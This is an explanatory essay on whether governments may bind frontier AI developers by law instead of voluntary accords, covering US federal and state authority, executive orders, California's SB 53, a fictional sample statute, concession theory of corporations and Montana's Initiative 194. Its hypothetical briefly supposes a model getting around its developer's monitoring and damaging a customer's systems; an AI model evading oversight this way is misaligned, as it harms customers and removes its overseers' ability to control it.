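# May governments regulate AI developers by law instead of relying on voluntary commitments?

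## The question, the parties and a sample statute

Regulation of frontier AI developers means binding law on how companies build, test and release the most capable general-purpose AI models. Much of these companies' safety work is voluntary. They publish policies and test their models for dangerous abilities, and for years no statute required them to. The European Union enacted its AI Act in 2024, and three US states have since passed narrower laws, but the US federal government has mostly relied on agreements with the companies. The latest is a White House accord whose signers include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the accord now has a deadline for hiring outside auditors, but that deadline has no statutory force.

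May a government regulate AI developers by law instead of relying on their voluntary commitments, and should it? People who argue about this are often arguing about different things, partly because the basic terms are ambiguous.

### Frontier developers, and what the rules are for

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models. Lawmakers need a measurable definition, so they mostly use computing power, often combined with a revenue test. California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, uses both. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years to do this, while ten thousand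 such chips would need just under four months. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total, so a company cannot avoid the threshold by splitting its training into stages. A "large" frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers.

Both numbers are stand-ins for what lawmakers care about. As training methods improve, a model that needs 10^26 operations today may need far fewer in two years. Revenue tracks a company's ability to pay for compliance but has little to do with danger. A laboratory with billions from investors and almost no sales would not count as large. California's legislature anticipated at least some of this. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and consider whether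 a company can tell in advance that the law covers it and whether outsiders can check. The European Union uses a lower computing threshold and lets regulators designate smaller models directly, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine laws, bills and voluntary codes by the Washington think tank CSIS.

The harms at issue are rare and very large. They include large-scale misuse, such as using a model to help make a biological weapon or attack computer networks; loss of control, in which a model acts outside the oversight of its developer or user; and serious accidents, in which a model does great damage that nobody intended. California's lawmakers set the threshold at a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property, and they excluded risks from information already publicly available in much the same form.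 The other American bills in the CSIS comparison have similar thresholds, while the European list also includes violations of rights and damage to the environment. Cyberattack is the least hypothetical of these dangers. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities across the major operating systems without human help, and the White House briefly considered reviewing the most capable models before release.

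Most proposals are built around the safety framework, a developer's written policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a set level of danger. The core of the policy is an if-then commitment. For instance, if tests show that a model could give a novice real help in making a pathogen, the company will hold the model back until certain safeguards are in place. In California, the framework must also cover outside assessment, the protection of model weights (the numbers that training adjusts, which a thief would try to steal) and the risks of using a model inside the company before its public release. But the company chooses its own danger levels, so a legal duty to follow a safety framework is only as strict as the framework.

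### Three questions in one

"May governments regulate AI developers by law instead of relying on voluntary commitments?" packs together three questions that need different kinds of answer.

Whether any government may impose binding duties on AI developers at all is a question about authority. Anyone who answers yes has to name a source for the power, such as the public's interest in safety or the fact that corporations exist by virtue of law, and then show that the duty does not violate a constitutional limit such as freedom of speech.

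Even if some public authority has the power to regulate AI developers, the one trying to use that power may not be the one that holds it. In a federal country, the question of which government may act comes up for almost every statute, and much of the American fight over AI law is about it.

Whether a binding rule is better than a voluntary commitment depends on how companies have behaved, what enforcement costs, and how quickly a rule becomes outdated. The constitutional texts do not answer this question.

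Politicians often move between these questions. President Trump's argument against US state AI laws is largely about which government should act, though it can sound like opposition to regulation itself. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, reports his view that letting all fifty states regulate AI is too risky in a race with China. His administration also asked Congress for national legislation that would override many of those state laws. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, likewise addressed which government should act when Trump announced an order against state AI laws in December 2025. He wrote that an executive order cannot displace what a state legislature does, but that Congress in theory could (Michigan Public, 2025). The vice president instead took a side on promises against rules in September 2026, when he said the administration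 preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). A government can prefer an accord and still have full power to legislate. California's legislature took the opposite side, finding that the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, but that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient".

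Whether a law is sensible and whether a government has the authority to pass it are separate questions, since a legislature can have full authority to pass a foolish law and another body can lack the power to impose a sensible one. Someone convinced that the companies' promises have failed has a reason to want a law, but must still identify a government with the authority to pass it.

The word "state" adds to the confusion because it has two meanings. In political philosophy, and in most of Europe, "the state" means government in general. In American politics, "the states" means the fifty US states, so a senator who says that states should not regulate AI may still be happy for Congress to do it. The two meanings are easy to confuse when discussing corporations, because US states create most American corporations. If a company is incorporated in Delaware, "the state created this company"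 is true of Delaware but false of the federal government. Below, "government" means any public authority and "US state" means one of the fifty.

### Who makes binding law in the United States

Congress can pass statutes only under powers that the Constitution lists. The most important of these for AI is the power over interstate commerce. US states do not need a listed power because they have a general authority, called the police power, to legislate for health, safety and welfare. When a US state's law conflicts with a valid federal law, the federal law displaces it, which is called preemption.

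Agencies fill in the details of the law, but they need a statute that authorises them to do so. California's legislature, for example, required the state's Office of Emergency Services to collect reports of critical safety incidents, and allowed it to name federal reporting rules that a company may follow instead of California's own. Courts decide whether a legislature, an agency or a president has exceeded their powers, but only after someone with a stake in the matter brings a case.

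An executive order is a written directive from the president. It can have the force of law, but only if it rests on the president's own constitutional powers or on power that Congress has delegated, according to *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), written for the Congressional Research Service. In practice, the authority usually comes from a statute, according to the Federal Judicial Center. In the leading case, *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court rejected President Truman's seizure of the country's steel mills. Justice Hugo Black's opinion, quoted in the National Constitution Center's *Defining the President's Constitutional Powers to Issue Executive Orders*, held that such an order must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. Courts still use the scale that Justice Robert Jackson set out in the same case: a president's power is strongest when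 Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has kept silent, and weakest when the president acts against its will.

Executive orders are also easy to undo. President Biden's 2023 order on AI used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute, to require developers to report on training runs above 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. If Congress had written the same requirement into a statute, he would have needed Congress to repeal it.

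Trump's order of December 2025, the one DeSantis objected to, shows what a president can and cannot do alone. Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, pointed out that it did not preempt a single US state law and could not have done so. The Brennan Center's *Trump's AI Order Is More Bark than Bite* (2025) also concluded that the Constitution does not give the president that power and that Congress has not delegated it to him. Trump could, however, instruct his own officials. He told the attorney general to set up a task force to sue US states over their AI laws, the Commerce Department to list the laws it found onerous, and agencies to look for grants they might withhold. Six months later, ABC News found no sign that the administration had taken a US state to court under the order or withheld any money. That slightly understates the order's effect,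 since the Justice Department had by then joined a lawsuit by the AI company xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, as the law firm Pillsbury noted, though the decision in that case rests with a judge.

A second order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* of June 2026, deals directly with frontier models. In it, Trump told agencies to design a voluntary scheme under which developers can give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. He added that nothing in that section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". He probably could not have created a general licensing requirement by order without a statute authorising it.

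By the autumn of 2026, Congress had not passed a general law on frontier models and had only pending bills, which are not binding. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes one from July, the FRONTIER Act, which would set national standards for transparency, independent audits and incident reports. McDaniel (2026) reported in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* that lawmakers had become more willing to regulate AI development by September, though progress might be slow.

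### The sample statute

Legal arguments about "regulating AI" are hard to judge in the abstract because courts rule on particular duties. The fictional statute below gives examples of these.

The statute applies to every frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each of them must do the following.

- Duty 1: publish a safety framework and follow it.
- Duty 2: report serious incidents to the government within 72 hours.
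- Duty 3: pass an independent audit every year.
- Duty 4: obtain a licence before releasing a new frontier model.
- Duty 5: accept duties 1 to 4 as terms of its corporate charter, the legal document that brings the company into being and defines its powers.

Suppose a developer with $2 billion in revenue finishes training a model in March. In the framework already on its website, the company promised not to release any model that fails a certain biological-weapons test until it has added safeguards. On a Monday morning, engineers discover that the model has been getting around the company's monitoring and has damaged a customer's systems. The company has until Thursday morning to tell the government. Later that year, an outside auditor checks the records to see, among other things, whether the company ran the biological-weapons test and what happened to the result. None of this by itself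 stops the company from releasing the model when it chooses, but Duty 4 requires it to wait for an agency's approval.

Duties 1 to 3 closely resemble requirements in the laws of California, New York and Illinois. Duty 4 goes well beyond those laws, although CSIS recalls that OpenAI publicly advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023. Duty 5 adds no test, report or audit. It changes only the legal basis of the other four, which the company would owe both as a business subject to the law and as a condition of its existence as a corporation. The argument about corporations begins with whether that condition gives a government any power it would otherwise lack.

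The sample statute could be an act of Congress or the law of a single US state, and some duties that are legally safe in one case are doubtful in the other. A court can also strike down one duty without the others. For example, a judge may strike down Duty 1 for forcing a company to speak against its will but leave the 72-hour reporting duty in force. The following sections therefore apply each legal test to each duty separately.

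## Whether the corporation's origin in law gives government authority over it

Large companies are almost always corporations, and a corporation exists only because some government's law allows people to create one. Some supporters of regulation argue that because the public made the company possible, the public may attach conditions. This argument rests on concession theory, the view that a corporation exists by government grant and that the government may therefore set the terms of the grant. Duty 5 of the sample statute applies this view by writing the other four duties into a developer's charter.

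The argument is that corporations have legal features that ordinary private law does not give to people who do business together, and that only government can supply those features in full. Because governments supplied them expecting the public to benefit, it concludes that a government may set the terms on which companies hold these features, and revise the terms if the public stops benefiting. History supports most of this. The final inference is the weak point, because someone who grants something for a good reason does not always keep the right to change the terms.

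### What governments granted, and why

Two people who run a business together without incorporating are usually partners. They own the firm's assets, and each personally owes its debts. In traditional partnership law, the partnership ends if one of them leaves. A corporation owns its assets, owes its own debts, and continues to exist when a shareholder leaves.

A corporation has legal personality, so it can own property, sign contracts, sue and be sued. England opened incorporation to ordinary businesses in 1844, largely so that people could sue them. The big joint stock companies of the time were legally partnerships, and whenever a partner joined or left, any lawsuit against the firm lapsed and the claimant had to start again. Parliament dealt with this by requiring larger businesses to incorporate, which gave them legal personality. Investors also benefited, because the business no longer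 had to be reconstituted whenever one of them sold their stake.

Limited liability means that shareholders can lose what they invested but do not owe the company's debts. Suppose a developer with $3 billion in assets owes $10 billion to people its model has harmed. The victims can divide the $3 billion, but they cannot take the shareholders' houses and savings to cover the other $7 billion. Parliament added this protection in 1855, eleven years after it made incorporation widely available. Historians have offered several reasons. Savers in the prosperous counties around London wanted to invest their money without running a business. Christian Socialists wanted an outlet for working people's savings, and a middle class disaffected by the Crimean War wanted its own way to get ahead. Many people expected faster economic growth. Lawyers also expected more work, so "granted for public benefit"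 does not describe every motive.

Finally, a corporation can last forever. Britain and parts of the United States have long limited the time a trust can tie up property, so that dead owners do not control what the living do with it. Governments exempted companies from such limits in the hope of economic growth. The English East India Company was the first English company with permanent capital, according to the legal historian Susan Watson, whose book Hardman (2024) reviews in *The Making of Corporate Legal Concession Theory*.

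Business people could have arranged only part of this by contract. In *Halket v Merchant Traders'* (1849), English judges upheld a limit on liability that the other side had accepted in a contract. But in *Walburn v Ingilby* (1833), they had already held that a company's own announcement of limited liability was "nugatory as to strangers", or worthless against people who had not agreed to it. A software customer can sign away any claim against a developer's shareholders, but a hospital whose network the developer's model attacks has made no such agreement.

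The same difficulty arises with shareholders' personal creditors. If a shareholder owes her bank $1 million, the bank can take her shares but not the company's computers. Lawyers call this entity shielding. Shareholders could not create it by an agreement among themselves, because the bank would not be a party. In *Privatizing Sovereignty, Socializing Property*, the political theorist David Ciepley concludes that private contract cannot fully reproduce the corporation, even with the help of a trust. Hardman notes that English businesses used private deeds to imitate chartered companies but never managed to copy all of their features.

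Governments also kept changing the terms on which corporations operated. In 1889 the House of Lords decided in *Derry v Peek* that investors could not recover damages from directors whose prospectus was false only through carelessness. Parliament changed the rule the following year. Unlike legislatures in the United States, Parliament was not bound by a written constitution.

### Dartmouth College and the reserved power

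Early American legislatures usually granted charters one at a time, for a bridge, a canal or a bank. They could ask each applicant what the public would get. In *Trustees of Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819), the US Supreme Court considered whether legislators could ask for more after granting a charter.

George III chartered Dartmouth College in 1769, with twelve trustees who chose their own successors. In 1815 the trustees removed the president, John Wheelock. According to Dartmouth's own history, he persuaded New Hampshire's governor to amend the charter and turn the college into a public institution called Dartmouth University. The legislature passed the amendments in 1816. The trustees sued for the college's records, seal and account books. They lost in the New Hampshire courts but won in the U.S. Supreme Court.

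Concession theorists often quote Chief Justice John Marshall's opinion in the Dartmouth College case. He wrote that a corporation is "an artificial being, invisible, intangible, and existing only in contemplation of ...", and that, as a "mere creature of law", it has only the properties its charter gives it. *What Was the Dartmouth College Case Really About* (2021), an article in the *Vanderbilt Law Review*, criticises the "talismanic meaning" that scholars have found in these two sentences. The criticism is fair, because Marshall wrote them in an opinion that ruled against the government.

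He began with the charity school that Eleazar Wheelock, the college's founder, had run at his own expense before there was a charter. The legislature could not have taken charge of the school's money merely because Wheelock used it to teach children. Incorporation then gave the school a long life and a convenient way to hold property. Neither turned its teachers into public officials, so the charter did not give the government "any new power over it".

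Marshall also answered the claim that a company owes the public something in return for its charter. Governments grant charters because they expect the college or canal to benefit the country. In his view, that benefit fully compensates the government, which therefore has no reason for "exacting a further compensation" later. A town that sells land cheaply to a factory in exchange for jobs cannot demand a public park ten years later because it once owned the land. The charter was a contract, and the Constitution forbids US states to pass laws impairing the obligation of contracts.

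This is a good reply to concession theory because it is consistent with nearly all of the theory's premises. Government did create the corporation, and did so for the public's benefit, but it is now bound by the agreement it made. The reply depends, however, on the terms of that agreement. Marshall refused to imply a power that the charter did not express. Justice Joseph Story, who agreed with the result but wrote separately, noted that a legislature can reserve the power to alter a charter when it grants one.

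US states put reserved power clauses, which let them change corporate charters after granting them, into individual charters, incorporation statutes and constitutions. A company formed under such a clause never received a promise of fixed terms. In *Calder v. Michigan* (1910), the Supreme Court upheld Michigan's repeal of a corporation's entire charter. The justices declined to examine the legislature's knowledge or motives and asked only whether the repeal went beyond the power reserved. The company's franchise from a city did not prevent the repeal, and neither did its contracts with other people, because a corporation "contracts subject, and not paramount, to reservations in its charter".

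The *Dartmouth College* decision is therefore not much of an obstacle to Duty 5 for a US state that has reserved this power. But the power comes from a term in the bargain, not from the government having created the company, and only the government that made the bargain has it. Delaware can use a reserved power over a Delaware charter, but California and Congress must find their authority elsewhere.

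### When anyone can incorporate

Legislatures gradually stopped choosing who could have a charter. In 1811 New York opened incorporation to anyone in certain industries, hoping to encourage investment. By the end of the century most countries had general incorporation laws, and forming a company took little more than paperwork. Many critics concluded that concession theory no longer held. Claassen (2022) explains in *Political theories of the business corporation* that a concession is an exception government makes for a chosen few, so incorporation stopped being one when it became available to everyone.

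The objection is weaker than it seems. Anyone who passes a test can have a driving licence, yet the government still sets the conditions. Claassen adds that corporations still depend on government for legal privileges that the workers and consumers they deal with lack.

General incorporation does create a different problem for concession theory. A legislature that chartered a canal company expected a canal in return, but one that lets anyone incorporate for any lawful purpose has not asked for any particular public benefit. Ciepley, quoted by Claassen, answers that business incorporation is itself "a state program for economic growth". If so, a profitable company that employs people and pays its taxes has already done much of what the programme was for. (In Britain, corporation tax brought in about £85 billion in 2023–24, close to a tenth of all tax receipts.) Requiring the company to pass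 a safety audit as well needs another justification, such as the danger of what it makes.

In a later article, Claassen argues that directors owe society two duties, one to create wealth and the other not to dominate other people in the economy. The second duty would give a government plenty to regulate. But that duty rests on the power companies have over others, and a very rich individual can have the same kind of power without a charter.

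### Opening the company's books

By 1900 the Supreme Court was regularly using the "creature" language against corporations. When an oil company complained that a Texas statute had taken away its liberty of contract, Justice Joseph McKenna replied that a corporation is "the creature of the law" and has only the powers given to it by the act that incorporated it. The Court repeated the passage a year later in *Hancock Mutual Life Insurance v. Warren*.

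The idea was most useful in *Hale v. Henkel* (1906). A federal grand jury investigating the tobacco trade for antitrust violations summoned Hale, the secretary and treasurer of MacAndrews & Forbes, and told him to bring the company's papers. He refused to hand them over or to answer questions about the business, and a judge held him in contempt. Justice Henry Brown wrote in the opinion, which FindLaw publishes, that an individual has rights older than the government and "owes no duty to the state" to open his business to an investigation that may incriminate him. But a corporation, Brown wrote, is "a creature of the state", presumably chartered for the public's benefit, and the legislature has a reserved right to find out whether it has exceeded its powers. The company therefore could not withhold its papers on the ground that they would incriminate it.

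This matters for Duties 2 and 3, which require a developer to report serious incidents and let an auditor see its records. Suppose the records show that the developer skipped the biological-weapons test it had promised to run. On Brown's reasoning, the company cannot withhold the records from investigators by claiming a right against self-incrimination, although an engineer might claim that right for herself.

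Government authority over a corporation depends less on who created it than Brown's language suggests. MacAndrews & Forbes was a New Jersey corporation, so the federal government had not created it. Brown replied that Congress regulates interstate commerce and can check that companies obey its laws "as if the corporation had been created by an act of Congress". He denied that this gave the federal government a general power to supervise state-chartered corporations. The federal power to inspect thus came from the power to regulate the business. Arkansas had not chartered the Hammond Packing Company either, but three years later, in *Hammond Packing Co. v. Arkansas*, the Court cited *Hale* when it allowed the state to demand the company's books in an antitrust suit, as the summary on Justia records.

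Brown also held that a corporation has some rights against government, even though government creates it. A corporation is still an association of individuals, he wrote, and in organising itself it "waives no constitutional immunities appropriate to such body". He found that the order for documents violated the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches because it demanded every agreement and all correspondence with six other companies, along with all letters received from more than a dozen. Hale still lost, because this flaw did not undo the contempt order. Justice John Marshall Harlan quoted the "artificial being" sentence and argued that a corporation cannot claim the Fourth Amendment's protection at all, but the majority did not follow him. A century later, in *Citizens United* (2010), the Court likewise refused to let the corporate form justify a limit on political spending. The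 backers of a ballot initiative in Montana have tried to get around that ruling by redefining corporate powers.

### Companies as "franchise governments"

The most ambitious modern version of the argument is Ciepley's *Beyond Public and Private* (2013), which holds that governments give a corporation its legal personality and also give its board the authority to govern the people and property inside it. Ciepley calls corporations "franchise governments", private bodies that exercise power a public authority has granted them. On this view, they are neither public nor private and need rules of their own.

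Ciepley argues that a board gets its right to give orders from the company's charter, and through the charter from the government. Most people assume that this right comes from the shareholders, much as a shopkeeper's comes from owning the shop and from contracts with the staff. But Ciepley points out that the company owns the assets, and that the charter sets up a board that starts running the company before there are any shareholders. He then asks whether private profit is a good enough reason to create a corporation, and whether employees might have a constitutional right to elect the board that rules them.

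He is right about the sequence, but it matters less than he thinks. The founders decided to form the company, wrote most of its charter and generally chose the first directors, while the government accepted a filing. Churches, universities and sports clubs can incorporate too, and few people think a club's committee exercises a share of public sovereignty. The legal scholar Eric Orts makes this comparison, and Claassen reports it as a standard complaint that concession theory respects freedom of enterprise too little.

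Watson offers a more modest account, which Hardman endorses. A modern company consists of a legal shell, which government provides, and a fund of money, which investors put into it. Investors could put the fund into another vehicle, such as a partnership or a trust, but only government can make the shell. A frontier developer divides fairly neatly along this line. A government gave it legal personality and gave its shareholders limited liability, while the capital, the researchers and the trained model came mostly from private effort. The danger that worries legislators is in the model, which would be just as able to help someone make a pathogen if a partnership had trained it.

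### The company as a web of contracts

The main rival to concession theory is the contract theory of the corporation, which holds that a corporation is a set of private agreements that the law merely recognises. The economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling gave the theory its modern form in 1976, when they described the firm as a legal fiction that serves as a "nexus" for contracts among investors, workers, suppliers and customers. The legal scholars Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel then applied the idea to corporate law. Langlois (2026), in *The Corporation as an Evolved Organizational Design*, summarises their view as being that corporate law supplies a standard-form contract, which people can adopt instead of negotiating every term themselves. If corporate law does only this, a government that rewrites the terms for its own purposes is interfering in other people's agreements.

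The strangers in *Walburn v Ingilby* are a problem for this theory. A standard form saves time for people who could have agreed to the same terms anyway, but the hospital in the earlier example never agreed to collect only from the company. An accident victim also can't charge for the risk in advance, as a bank does when it sets a higher interest rate for a risky borrower. Even if the form only saved time and legal fees, some businesses would be profitable only because of that saving, so the government would still have helped bring them into existence. Langlois, who is unsympathetic to concession theory, accepts that law, and not private contract alone, constitutes the corporation.

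He denies that anything follows about whom a company should serve. Contracts cannot foresee everything, so somebody must have the right to decide what they leave open. He thinks shareholders are the least bad choice, because everyone else can bargain for fixed terms while shareholders receive only what is left over. He thinks theories that would have managers balance the interests of everyone affected are unsuited to an uncertain world, because they assume knowledge that nobody has. This is a serious objection to a law that requires directors to pursue the public good in general, but it has little force against one that requires them to report an incident within 72 hours.

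Contract theorists need laws of the second kind. Their case for running companies in the shareholders' interest assumes that everyone else can protect themselves by contract. Claassen explains that they make an exception for harm to outsiders, which contracts cannot deal with, and leave government to make the rules that prevent it. Milton Friedman, the economist most closely associated with the view, wanted managers to make money "while conforming to the basic rules of the society". A model that helps a stranger attack a power grid harms people who have no contract with its developer. A contract theorist may well therefore object to Duty 5, which changes the company's constitution, but has no ground in the theory for rejecting Duties 1 to 4. If governments leave such harm to voluntary promises, one premise of the argument for letting boards concentrate on profit no longer holds.

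### Markets need government too

In *The Corporation's Governmental Provenance and Its Significance* (2018), the philosopher Abraham Singer criticizes concession theory, though he agrees that corporations cannot exist without government. He argues that markets and contracts cannot exist without it either. Contracts are worth having because courts enforce them, and property also depends on law. If dependence on government made an activity answerable to the public, nearly all economic life would be answerable, so origin alone cannot distinguish corporations from other businesses.

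Singer thinks public institutions are justified, other things being equal, in rearranging both corporate and non-corporate business to serve social and political values. He considers the corporation special only in a practical sense, because it gives government a more direct means of bringing morality into the economy.

A defender of concession theory can answer that depending on the law for limited liability differs from depending on it to enforce contracts, because limited liability shifts losses onto people who never agreed to bear them, while contract enforcement holds people to terms they accepted. This difference is real, and it gives government a special reason to protect uncompensated victims, for instance by requiring a company to hold enough capital or insurance to pay them. But it justifies little beyond that. Shareholders' protection from a developer's creditors would be an odd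 reason to require the developer to publish a safety framework.

Singer's point is easiest to see by comparing two developers that have trained equally capable models with equal amounts of computing power, one a corporation and the other a general partnership of very wealthy people. Concession theory supports rules for the corporation but provides almost no basis for regulating the partnership. Any sensible safety law would cover both because of what their models can do, and a legislature can regulate the corporation for that reason without mentioning where corporations come from. A US state would normally rely on its police power to do this.

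### What the argument can support

Concession theory is strongest as a reply to the objection that government has no place in a developer's private business. Suppose a developer raises this objection to the annual audit in Duty 3, claiming that its internal testing is private. A statute allowed the developer to become a legal person, and another rule protects its shareholders from its debts. Its business was therefore never purely private, and it will need a better objection, such as the audit's cost or a constitutional right.

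Legislatures write the rules for corporations, so they share the blame for the results when they keep rules that encourage companies to take risks at other people's expense. They may have kept those rules because the companies lobbied them to, and the same companies will lobby over any AI statute. But legislatures can have good reasons to hesitate before changing the rules. Investors fund long projects partly because they trust governments not to keep changing the terms, and if one government changes them drastically, companies can move to another jurisdiction or choose a different legal form.

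The fact that corporations are created by law also does not help a legislature choose a rule. It would support a 72-hour deadline for incident reports just as well as a 72-day one, and it would even support a law that forbade developers to publish their safety tests. To make that choice, legislators need evidence about accidents, costs and how companies behave. They also need to respect the rights that companies keep after incorporation. If Duty 1 forces a developer to speak in a way that the First Amendment forbids, the developer's charter does not make that requirement lawful, just as MacAndrews & Forbes's charter did not make an unreasonable demand for its papers lawful.

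## What happens when government regulates through corporate law

On 3 November 2026, about 65% of Montana's voters approved Initiative 194, which stops corporations from spending money on elections. Relying on concession theory, its drafters rewrote the list of powers that Montana gives corporations to leave out political spending, rather than forbidding the spending outright. Duty 5 of the sample statute similarly attaches safety duties to the terms on which a developer exists, so the court fight over the Montana law is the best current guide to how judges might treat it.

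### Montana's Initiative 194

The law applies to every "artificial person", which the Montana Secretary of State's *Ballot Language for Initiative No. 194 (I-194)* defines as an entity that owes its existence, legal status or limited liability to Montana law. The definition covers nonprofits, partnerships and trusts as well as business corporations. It also covers entities formed elsewhere that do business or hold property in Montana. They all keep the powers "necessary or convenient" to their lawful purposes, except for "political spending power", the legal capacity to spend money or anything else of value for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. News and commentary are exempt, and political committees may still spend.

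Suppose a Montana mining company pays $50,000 in 2027 for advertisements against a ballot measure. The payment is void, and the company forfeits its "charter privileges", which include limited liability and perpetual duration. If it then went bankrupt owing $2 million, its creditors could presumably pursue the shareholders for the debt. To get its privileges back, the company would have to give up the full $50,000, certify that it will obey the law in future, and meet any further conditions the legislature sets.

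The forfeiture is a smaller risk for out-of-state companies because it covers only privileges that come from Montana law. A Delaware company that bought the same advertisements would keep its shareholders' limited liability, which comes from Delaware law. It might lose its right to operate in Montana, since the ballot summary says a violator forfeits "all privileges to do business in Montana". But the forfeiture section itself lists only limited liability and similar features, so a court would have to decide whether it also covers permission to do business.

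Montana voters had already approved a direct ban in 1912, after years in which copper magnates dominated the state's politics. The US Supreme Court struck it down in 2012 based on *Citizens United*, as the Flathead Beacon recounts. Initiative 194 is an attempt to reach the same result by another legal route.

Business groups including the Montana Chamber of Commerce tried to keep the measure off the ballot. The Montana Supreme Court unanimously dismissed their challenge in April, according to Montana Public Radio's *State Supreme Court dismisses challenge to 'dark money' initiative* (2026). The groups had asked the court to let the attorney general reject a measure as plainly unconstitutional. The court replied in *Montana Mining Assn. v. A. Knudsen* that a long line of cases limits his authority to judge a proposal's substance, so the dismissal was not an endorsement of the measure.

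The federal lawsuit, *Frontier Institute v. Knudsen*, began at 11:15 on election night, 18 minutes before the Associated Press called the result. The plaintiffs include several Montana nonprofits and the state Republican Party, according to the Free Speech Center's *After win at the ballot box, The Montana Plan draws legal challenge* (2026). Although the party is not a corporation, it sued because corporations help pay for its campaigning, as Winger explained in *Federal Lawsuit Filed to Overturn Montana Initiative* (2026).

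Montana's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, then told the court that he would not defend the law because he believes it violates the First Amendment. He will still enforce it until a court rules (XL Country 100.7, *Should Montana's Attorney General Defend Laws Voters Approve?*). The group behind the initiative has asked to defend it in his place (O'Brien, 2026, *With AG out, group steps up to defend Mont. ban*). By late November, no judge had ruled on whether the law is constitutional. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a court blocks it.

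Hawaii's legislature acted before Montana's voters did. Governor Josh Green signed its bill, SB 2471, into law as Act 11 on 14 May 2026. The act applies equally to local companies and to outside companies doing business in Hawaii, and takes effect on 1 July 2027. *Act 11 lawsuit tracker* (Wing, 2026), a page published by a group that supports the law, describes two federal suits against the act. The Grassroot Institute of Hawaii, a think tank, filed the first in June, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce filed the second in September. The same judge has both cases and had decided neither by mid-November.

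Unlike Montana, Hawaii has so far defended its law in court. But the governor is replacing the attorney general who defended it, and Fukumoto (2026), in *Will Hawaiʻi AG Defend New Rules On Money In Politics?*, urged state senators to ask the nominee where he stands on the law.

### Charging rights as the price of a charter

The lawsuits depend on a question that the US Supreme Court has decided both ways. In *Austin v. Michigan Chamber of Commerce* (1990), a business association wanted to buy a newspaper advertisement supporting a candidate for the Michigan legislature. Michigan law barred corporations from using their general funds for this, though they could set up a separate political fund and ask people to contribute to it.

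The Court upheld the law by six votes to three. Justice Thurgood Marshall reasoned that limited liability, perpetual life and favourable rules on assets help corporations accumulate money. People put that money into a company because they want its products or its profits, so the amount is not a measure of how many of them share its politics. He concluded that a legislature that had granted those legal benefits could stop companies from using them to gain an unfair advantage in elections. This reasoning applied concession theory to speech, and it remained the law for twenty years.

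Justice Antonin Scalia dissented. He accepted that corporations receive special advantages from government but denied that government could demand "the forfeiture of First Amendment rights" in return. He pointed out that many other people receive special advantages, from tax breaks to cash subsidies, and nobody thinks they give up their right to speak.

His view prevailed in *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission* (2010). A nonprofit corporation had made a film attacking Hillary Clinton and wanted to offer it through video-on-demand during the 2008 primaries, when federal law barred corporations from paying for such broadcasts. Five of the nine justices overruled *Austin*. Justice Anthony Kennedy quoted and adopted Scalia's sentence about what government may demand in return for corporate advantages. He also rejected the argument that companies could speak through political committees.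 A committee is a separate association with its own members and paperwork, he reasoned, so a company that has one still cannot speak for itself.

Scalia's point is an instance of the unconstitutional conditions doctrine, the rule that government may not make a benefit depend on giving up a constitutional right. A city does not have to offer free parking, but if it does, it cannot limit the offer to residents who promise not to criticise the mayor. In *Perry v. Sindermann* (1972), a Texas public college declined to renew the contract of a teacher who had publicly criticised its governing board. The Court held that he could sue even though he had no formal right to another year's work, because a government that can refuse a benefit for many reasons still cannot refuse it to punish speech.

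Opponents of Montana's Initiative 194 likewise argue that it would let a company keep limited liability only if the company gives up political speech that the First Amendment protects.

### Whether a power never granted is a right taken away

The law's defenders deny that it takes anything away. Tom Moore of the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, developed the legal theory behind the Montana and Hawaii laws. Unlike a person, who needs no permission to spend money on politics, a corporation can do only what the law gives it power to do, and nineteenth-century legislatures often gave very little. A company chartered to run a railway could not open a bank, and courts could void the contracts it made if it tried. Moore argues that the right to speak protects a corporation's use of powers it already has but does not oblige a US state to grant them. He told Montana Free Press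 that the Court did not hold in *Citizens United* that a state must give corporations the capacity to spend in politics. In Reason's *Hawaii's end run around ‘Citizens United’ faces a First Amendment roadblock* (2026), he said the justices had assumed states would never change the powers they grant.

Moore is right that the Supreme Court has never ruled on a law in this form. He can also cite cases in which government lawfully declined to support speech. In *Regan v. Taxation With Representation* (1983), the Court let Congress deny a tax subsidy for charities' lobbying, partly because a charity could still lobby through an unsubsidized affiliate. Montana's drafters left political committees open as a similar alternative.

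Even so, the challengers have the better argument. Under *Citizens United*, a separate committee does not make up for silencing the corporation itself. And if a legislature could avoid the First Amendment by calling a right a power, it could remove any other right the same way. It could withdraw a company's power to publish criticism of the governor or to hire a lawyer to fight a regulation, and claim each time that the company had lost no right.

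The wording of Initiative 194 also weakens Moore's reply. A limit on powers would most naturally describe kinds of business, as the old railway charters did. The initiative's limit depends instead on the message, since a company may buy newspaper space to sell soap but not to oppose a tax. The drafters also called the absence of political spending power "a condition of state-conferred legal status and charter privileges", which is close to the language of the doctrine they need to avoid.

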